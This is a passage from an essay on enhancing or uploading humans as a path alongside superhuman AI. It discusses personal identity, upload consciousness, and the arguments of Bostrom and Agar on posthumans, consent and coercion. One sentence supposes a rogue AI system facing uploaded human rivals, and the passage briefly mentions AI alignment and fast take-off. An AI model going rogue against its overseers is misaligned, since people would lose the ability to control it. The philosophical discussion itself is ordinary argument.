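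The current call to enhance people before building superhuman AI is less ambitious and more urgent. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might solve alignment on the first try. It argues that humans come "pre-aligned", because they share basic motives and can usually understand one another's reasoning. Smarter people might also negotiate better treaties, and if they sped up medical progress, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. Yudkowsky once dismissed enhancement as too slow to matter, but he and Soares now want a global ban on advanced AI, which would give enhancement time to work.

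*Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong post, objects that genetic methods are too slow and that a person with an IQ of 200 might not be able to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. The second objection only partly applies, because enhanced researchers are meant to design the AI safely before it exists, not to outwit it afterwards. The delay is a more serious problem, since AI development would have to wait at least twenty years for children from embryos selected now to start research careers. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible. But that depends on gradual progress, and a fast take-off might leave no time to reach an agreement after the danger becomes visible.

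Longer lives would make such a wait easier to accept. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent without superintelligence, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. Slowing ageing might therefore help the people-first plan more than a small gain in intelligence would.

The third order would keep people and machines roughly level. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that developers build AI to do research with people instead of improving itself alone. Keeping humans involved would give them more chances to notice mistakes. But having a better research partner would not by itself uplift them.

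*A Path to Human Autonomy* proposes keeping AI as an obedient tool while humans "grow to keep up" through gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and eventually uploading. Uploaded people could copy and improve themselves as fast as an AI could, so a rogue system would face rivals with a head start. The essay admits that competition might push these people to edit out their human values, which would make them as dangerous as the AI they were guarding against.

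Its timetable is a more immediate problem. According to the essay, putting the leading AI companies under government control would delay progress by two or perhaps three years. The essay forecasts the first complete scan of a human brain no earlier than the mid-2030s, and a working emulation a couple of years after that. Unless governments could delay AI for much longer than the essay says is possible, machines would reach superintelligence before people could keep up with them.

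## Whether uplifted people would still be themselves

The last condition for an uplift is that people survive it as themselves. This is hard to judge because even a perfect copy of someone may not be that person. Chalmers imagines a twin identical to him, molecule for molecule. The twin thinks and feels exactly as Chalmers does, but if someone kills Chalmers but not the twin, Chalmers is still dead. A machine with all of someone's memories might likewise be only a digital twin of that person.

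### What makes someone the same person

On the *biological* view, people survive as long as their living brain or body does, so someone who lost every memory in an accident would still have survived it. On the *psychological* view, people survive as long as a chain of memories, intentions and character traits continues, with each stage causing the next. Many advocates of uploading hold a version of this view called *patternism*, which treats a person as something like the program a brain runs. Kurzweil compared himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water constantly changes. On the *closest-continuer* view, people survive as whoever is most closely connected to them afterwards.

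Philosophers also disagree about whether survival is anything more than such connections. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, imagines an operation that replaces half of your brain with silicon circuits. The patient who wakes up has the other half of your brain and many of your traits. Most people feel that this patient must either be you or not be you, even if nobody can tell which. On the *further-fact* view, they are right, perhaps because each person has an indivisible soul.

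On the *deflationary* view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, there is no such fact. Weir compares this to asking whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Once we know how far its people, territory, culture and politics carried over, we only have to decide how to use the words "same nation".

The table shows what each view implies, assuming that uploads are conscious.

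| View | Gradual enhancement of a living brain | Gradual replacement of the brain | Scan that destroys the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | You survive | You die at some point | You die |
| Psychological | You survive if enough memory and character carry over | You survive | You probably survive |
| Closest-continuer | You survive | You survive | You survive, if nobody else is a closer match |
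| Further-fact | You very likely survive if your consciousness is continuous | The same | Unclear |
| Deflationary | About as good as ordinary survival | Nearly as good | Somewhat less good |

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 54 per cent of those who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent thought it would be survival. Yet the psychological view was the most popular account of personal identity, with 44 per cent. Respondents were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, which 40 per cent called death and 35 per cent survival. The teletransporter produces a living brain, so part of the difference may come from doubts that a computer could be conscious.

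### Whether an upload would be conscious

Chalmers imagines engineers replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The patient behaves just as before throughout, and still claims to be conscious when no living brain is left. By then, the patient's consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component switched off an entire mind, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely. If it faded, the patient might at some point have seen only in black and white while still praising the colours of a sunset and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness stayed, and that it depends on how a system is organised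 rather than what it is made of. Although a simulated rainstorm is not wet, a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks simulated consciousness would likewise be real consciousness.

This is a good argument, but not a proof. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. The patient's brain, however, works perfectly. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) lists the replacement argument among the challenges that non-physicalist theories of mind have to answer.

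*Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) reverses the experiment, gradually replacing a silicon system's parts with living neurons, and argues that the reversal exposes deep tensions in the case for gradual uploading. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious would say consciousness appears during the replacement, while Chalmers would say the silicon system was conscious from the start. Neither could prove this from the system's behaviour, because it never changes. The reversal therefore weakens any confidence based on how normal the patient seems, though it leaves Chalmers's argument about fading intact.

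The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried about the risk. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she warns that if AI can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end a person's conscious life. The patient would become what philosophers call a *zombie*, which behaves normally but feels nothing. A trial of such chips could not rule this out by asking the patients, since a zombie would also report that the operation had succeeded. If the whole species became zombies, the uplift might look like a success even though nobody was conscious.

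### The duplicate problem

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the one who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a clinic that scans a man called Dave without harming him and creates an upload, DigiDave. The man who walks out, BioDave, still has Dave's body. He would naturally keep Dave's house and friends and regard DigiDave as a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

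Schneider takes a similar case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan he is still in the scanner and still dying. The android takes over his legal identity and possessions, and the original Jake has to live out his days on the Moon. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, both would be Jake, but they are plainly two different people.

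A closest-continuer theorist can reply that DigiDave, the upload, is Dave only if BioDave, the biological original, is gone. On that view, whether Dave survives in a computer in Dublin could depend on whether a surgeon in Boston destroys a brain. Parfit answered that someone can survive as two people without being identical to either. Chalmers thinks this is an optimist's best reply, though it doesn't settle which of the two owns Dave's house.

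Schneider suggests that remaining the same person may require a continuous path through space and time as well as the right pattern. This would explain why the man on the Moon is Jake and the android is not. She says this requirement would rule out any kind of uploading as a way to survive. It clearly rules out scanning, but if engineers replaced a brain's parts one by one inside the skull, the brain would still follow a continuous path. Her stronger objection to gradual replacement is therefore that it might end consciousness.

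### The case for gradual uploading

Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Changing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't seem enough to turn one person into another, so the patient is the same person at the end of each month as at the start. The patient after 100 months is therefore still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to identify a month in which Dave died or, if the engineers replaced one neuron at a time, a single neuron whose replacement killed him.

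A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave died slowly. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, so the same reasoning might mean that ordinary life is slowly killing us. He thinks the case is strongest if Dave stays awake, because an unbroken stream of consciousness then runs from the old brain to the new one.

The replacement could also take hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives at all of these speeds, it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should kill him. But instant replacement is very like a scan that destroys the original, and the duplicate problem seemed to show that such a scan is fatal. The two arguments can't both be sound, and Chalmers does not claim to know which one fails. He leans towards optimism and would happily upload gradually, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

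Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, explains why the speed of replacement could matter. A tree survives when it loses its leaves and grows new ones, but if something destroyed and replaced every cell in an instant, the result would be a new tree. Weber thinks the difference lies in *immanent causation*, in which an object's own earlier states bring about its later ones. During slow replacement, old and new parts work together, so the brain's earlier states largely produce its later ones, whereas a scanner and a factory produce a copy. For the same reason, putting all the original matter of a crumbled Michelangelo statue back in place would only create a replica.

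This supports Chalmers's preference for gradual uploading without relying on the intuition that slow changes are safer. It doesn't settle the matter, because people may not persist the way trees and statues do. On a psychological view, a scan could also connect the old mind to the new one closely enough for the person to survive, since the original brain determines every detail of the copy. Wang (2026) rejects uploading altogether, arguing that an unconscious upload would be pointless and that a conscious one would be an "it" and no longer "me". The second claim needs a separate argument against gradual uploading, which has no obvious moment when "me" becomes "it".

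An upload might also need its old body to remain the same person. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a generic body would be enough. People keep their identity and memories after losing limbs or receiving retinal or cochlear implants, which suggests that much of the original body is dispensable.

### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit used the possibility of duplicates to argue, more radically, that memories, plans and character are worth carrying forward, but that it doesn't matter whether the person who has them is you. Suppose a clinic copies your mind to one computer and you survive there. If it had also made a second copy, neither could be you, since they would be two people with equal claims to be you. But the second copy takes nothing from the first, so if the first is as good for you as survival when it is the only copy, it should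 be just as good when there are two.

Weir thinks transhumanists face a dilemma. They want to become posthuman so that they can enjoy the result themselves, which makes sense only if identity matters deeply. But they think uploading can work because they regard a person as just a pattern, and by Parfit's argument, identity does not matter deeply if a person is just a pattern.

Chalmers's discussion of the deflationary view suggests that an upload would lose little that we have now. If nobody has a soul that guarantees survival, then even an ordinary person's survival until tomorrow is only a matter of psychological connections to who they are today. This argument is reasonable for an upload that closely resembles the original, but less so for a large uplift. Parfit thought we had less reason to care about a future person as these connections grew weaker, and a superintelligent successor might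 share very little with the original person.

The same difficulty affects people who die before an uplift arrives, such as the grandparents Yudkowsky hoped to save. Chalmers considers whether a superintelligence could rebuild them from brain scans, recordings, writings and other people's memories. He sees a problem if the dead person had an identical twin, because the reconstruction might match both equally well. Gan (2026), in *Digital survival with griefbots*, defends a theory on which survival comes in degrees and a program imitating a dead person could partly preserve them. Even if that is right, a program that imitated a grandmother's turns of phrase would preserve very little of her, so making it more capable would hardly uplift her.

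### Enhancement without uploading

People could also change too much while keeping their own brains. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have the better life, but Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, aims and skills to become him, so there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman need not be like this. He believes identity is safest if:

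- the change adds abilities without removing any,
- it happens gradually,
- the person freely and competently chooses each step,
- they can still use their old abilities from time to time,
- they keep their memories and many of their basic desires,
- they keep many of their relationships, and
- the change makes sense as part of their life story.

Longer life passes this test most easily. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could remain the same person for 200 years, because nobody would remember so far back or plan that far ahead. Bostrom answers that better memory could be one of the enhancements, and that adults can't remember infancy either. We don't think it is bad for babies to grow up, even though it changes them enormously. He argues that any standard of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would also rule out becoming an adult.

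The comparison with a baby growing up is fair as far as identity goes. But a baby has no career, marriage or considered opinions to lose, so the comparison gives weaker support to the claim that an adult should welcome a change of the same size.

### Whether the change would be good for the person

Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The capacities he discusses are healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He leaves out cost, risk and the effects on society.

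Bostrom's main evidence is that people who already have more of a capacity tend to value it. Most healthy 90-year-olds want another year, and they know more about being 90 than a 20-year-old does. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager as others to become more musical. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if further gains stopped being worthwhile exactly where the human range ends. He also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. If someone climbed the ridge and saw plains, forests and a sea, the tribe would have good reason to think some of the best things lay outside the valley.

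People's stated wishes are less reliable. In one survey Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent thought that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that the second question felt more like a real choice. This is a good reason not to treat a casual refusal of longer life as final. The evidence about cognition is weaker, because Bostrom relies partly on anecdote and admits that the most gifted people may have wanted the gift more from the start.

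In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues that the value of many experiences depends on the species having them, which gives us a strong reason to remain human. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He doesn't think posthumans would be inferior. Agar (2014) explains in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that he thinks there is nothing objectively inferior about chimpanzees either, but his values make it wrong for him to become one. People love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and they love their families in distinctively human ways, but a posthuman might find all this trivial.

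Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, gives another example. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he worries about a brain chip that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. A player with the chip could match the machine but would miss out on developing a talent over many years. The reviewer answers that such brilliant people would find harder problems to enjoy. Bostrom argues that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg's difficult music can still delight in folk songs. An enhanced reader might therefore keep enjoying Austen and gain much else, provided the enhancement did not take away the old pleasures.

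Agar's critics suggest making the change gradually, so that each stage resembles the last. He replies that dementia is no better when it comes on slowly. This shows that gradual change can be bad, but not that enhancement is like dementia, which takes abilities away. Agar has to show that radical enhancement would destroy attachments we have good reason to keep. His argument is strongest where new abilities would displace existing attachments, and weakest for longer life, which he says this argument gives no reason to reject.

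### A mouse with human intelligence

Raising people to the level of Chalmers's AI++ would be like raising a mouse to human intelligence. Suppose scientists do this over several years by adding neurons to a living mouse's brain and enlarging its skull and body to make room. The resulting animal can talk, read and do algebra.

On the biological view, the mouse has survived, though only about one in 1,200 of its neurons is original. On the psychological view, whether it has survived is much less clear. The new creature may remember a nest and still like seeds, but almost everything it now thinks about would have meant nothing to the mouse.

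Bostrom considers a related objection, that it would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron or for a fly to start living like a raven. He answers that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas what is good for a person can depend on what would interest them under suitable conditions. A mouse can feel, so unlike a clover it has real interests. It wants food, warmth and safety, and it gains if uplift brings more of these, but it never wanted algebra. We could ask what the mouse would want if it were rational and well informed, but a mouse that could judge the value of algebra would already be the uplifted creature.

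Agar's argument is also weak when applied to the mouse, which has little that higher intelligence might spoil. By his standard, a human has more reason to refuse uplift than a mouse does, because a human has deeper attachments, such as a marriage or favourite novels.

Most plausibly, the mouse gained some comfort and safety, but most of the benefit went to somebody who scarcely existed before. After a more modest uplift, a woman who became twice as quick at mathematics and lived to 200 could still know her children, finish her book and be glad that she had agreed. If she ended up as far above her old self as we are above mice, her old life might matter to her about as much as the nest does to the talking mouse. Whether people themselves gain from an uplift therefore depends partly on how large it is.

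### Agreeing to become someone else

Unlike a mouse, a person can agree to be uplifted or refuse. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the transhumanist position as giving individuals broad discretion over which enhancements they use on themselves. That discretion is hard to use well when people can't understand the outcome. Bostrom compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and suggests that we may be missing posthuman emotions in the same way.

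People already make choices that change their values, such as migrating, starting a new career or converting to a religion, and Bostrom says we should not hold technological change to a stricter standard. But migrants can often return and can usually ask people like themselves who went before them, while the first person to become radically enhanced could do neither.

An enhanced person's approval afterwards doesn't justify the enhancement. Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people, who keep their memories but adopt alien values and then try to persuade everyone else to join them. Their enthusiasm can't justify the takeover, because the takeover produced it. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that Romans felt threatened by Christians in much the same way, and segregationists by the civil rights movement. So neither other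 people's horror at a person's new values nor that person's satisfaction with them is good evidence of whether the values are better or worse.

Agar treats this as a question of whose judgment has authority. Parents stop eight-year-olds from marrying or joining the army because the adults those children will become would know better. He thinks adults who expect to become posthuman should likewise judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. Those who don't expect to can reject the enhanced self's judgment, even if that self would consider their lifelong love of Austen worthless. People who are still undecided face a difficulty, because they must choose which self's judgment to trust before either has authority over them.

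Consent would mean most if the changes came in small steps, with time to live with each one and a way back. Someone who had spent a year with a slightly better memory could compare it with their old one and decide whether to go further. After fifty steps, though, the person agreeing to the next might want things that the original person would have hated. Ageing can also change what people want, and we don't let 20-year-olds veto what they will do at 60, but people have decades to get used to those changes and might have only weeks in a fast uplift.

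Other people also have a stake in the decision. Bostrom supposes that Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, whose strongest wish is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might then be bad for Mr Bloggs overall, even if it made him healthier and wiser, because it would break the commitment he cares about most.

### Whether people could refuse

In the PhilPeople survey, 45 per cent of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they would not. Competition for jobs might lead some people to change their minds about enhancement. Schneider notes that advocates already present merging with AI as a way to avoid becoming outmoded at work. Someone who accepts an implant for that reason has agreed to it in a weaker sense than someone who simply wants one.

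The first volunteers could be under even more pressure. Agar predicts that few healthy, secure young people would risk their lives in trials of anti-ageing treatments, so researchers would pay poor and desperate people to take part. These volunteers would have formally consented, but richer people would receive most of the benefit. The reviewer agrees that this would be wrong, but thinks Agar is speculating about whether it would happen.

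Agar also fears that radically enhanced people would have a higher moral status than everyone else. We save a person from a burning building before a cat, and by the same reasoning rescuers might have to save an enhanced person before an ordinary one. The reviewer replies that people with greater moral insight might treat the unenhanced better than we treat animals. That is possible, but the right to refuse enhancement isn't worth much if those who refuse must rely on the kindness of the enhanced.

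People can be free to refuse enhancement even if refusing means falling behind others. If enhanced surgeons make fewer mistakes, patients are entitled to prefer them, and a surgeon who refused enhancement has not been wronged. But he has been coerced if refusing means losing medical care, legal protection or the means to live. If machines did most of the work, even moderately enhanced people might not be employable, so a secure income for everyone would remove much of the economic pressure to accept enhancement.

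Political power is harder to protect. Agar warns that a world of enhanced and unenhanced people could lead to tyranny by posthumans. Even without tyranny, enhanced citizens might debate public matters using arguments that nobody else could follow. Unenhanced people could then keep their votes and incomes but have no way to judge the laws that guaranteed them.
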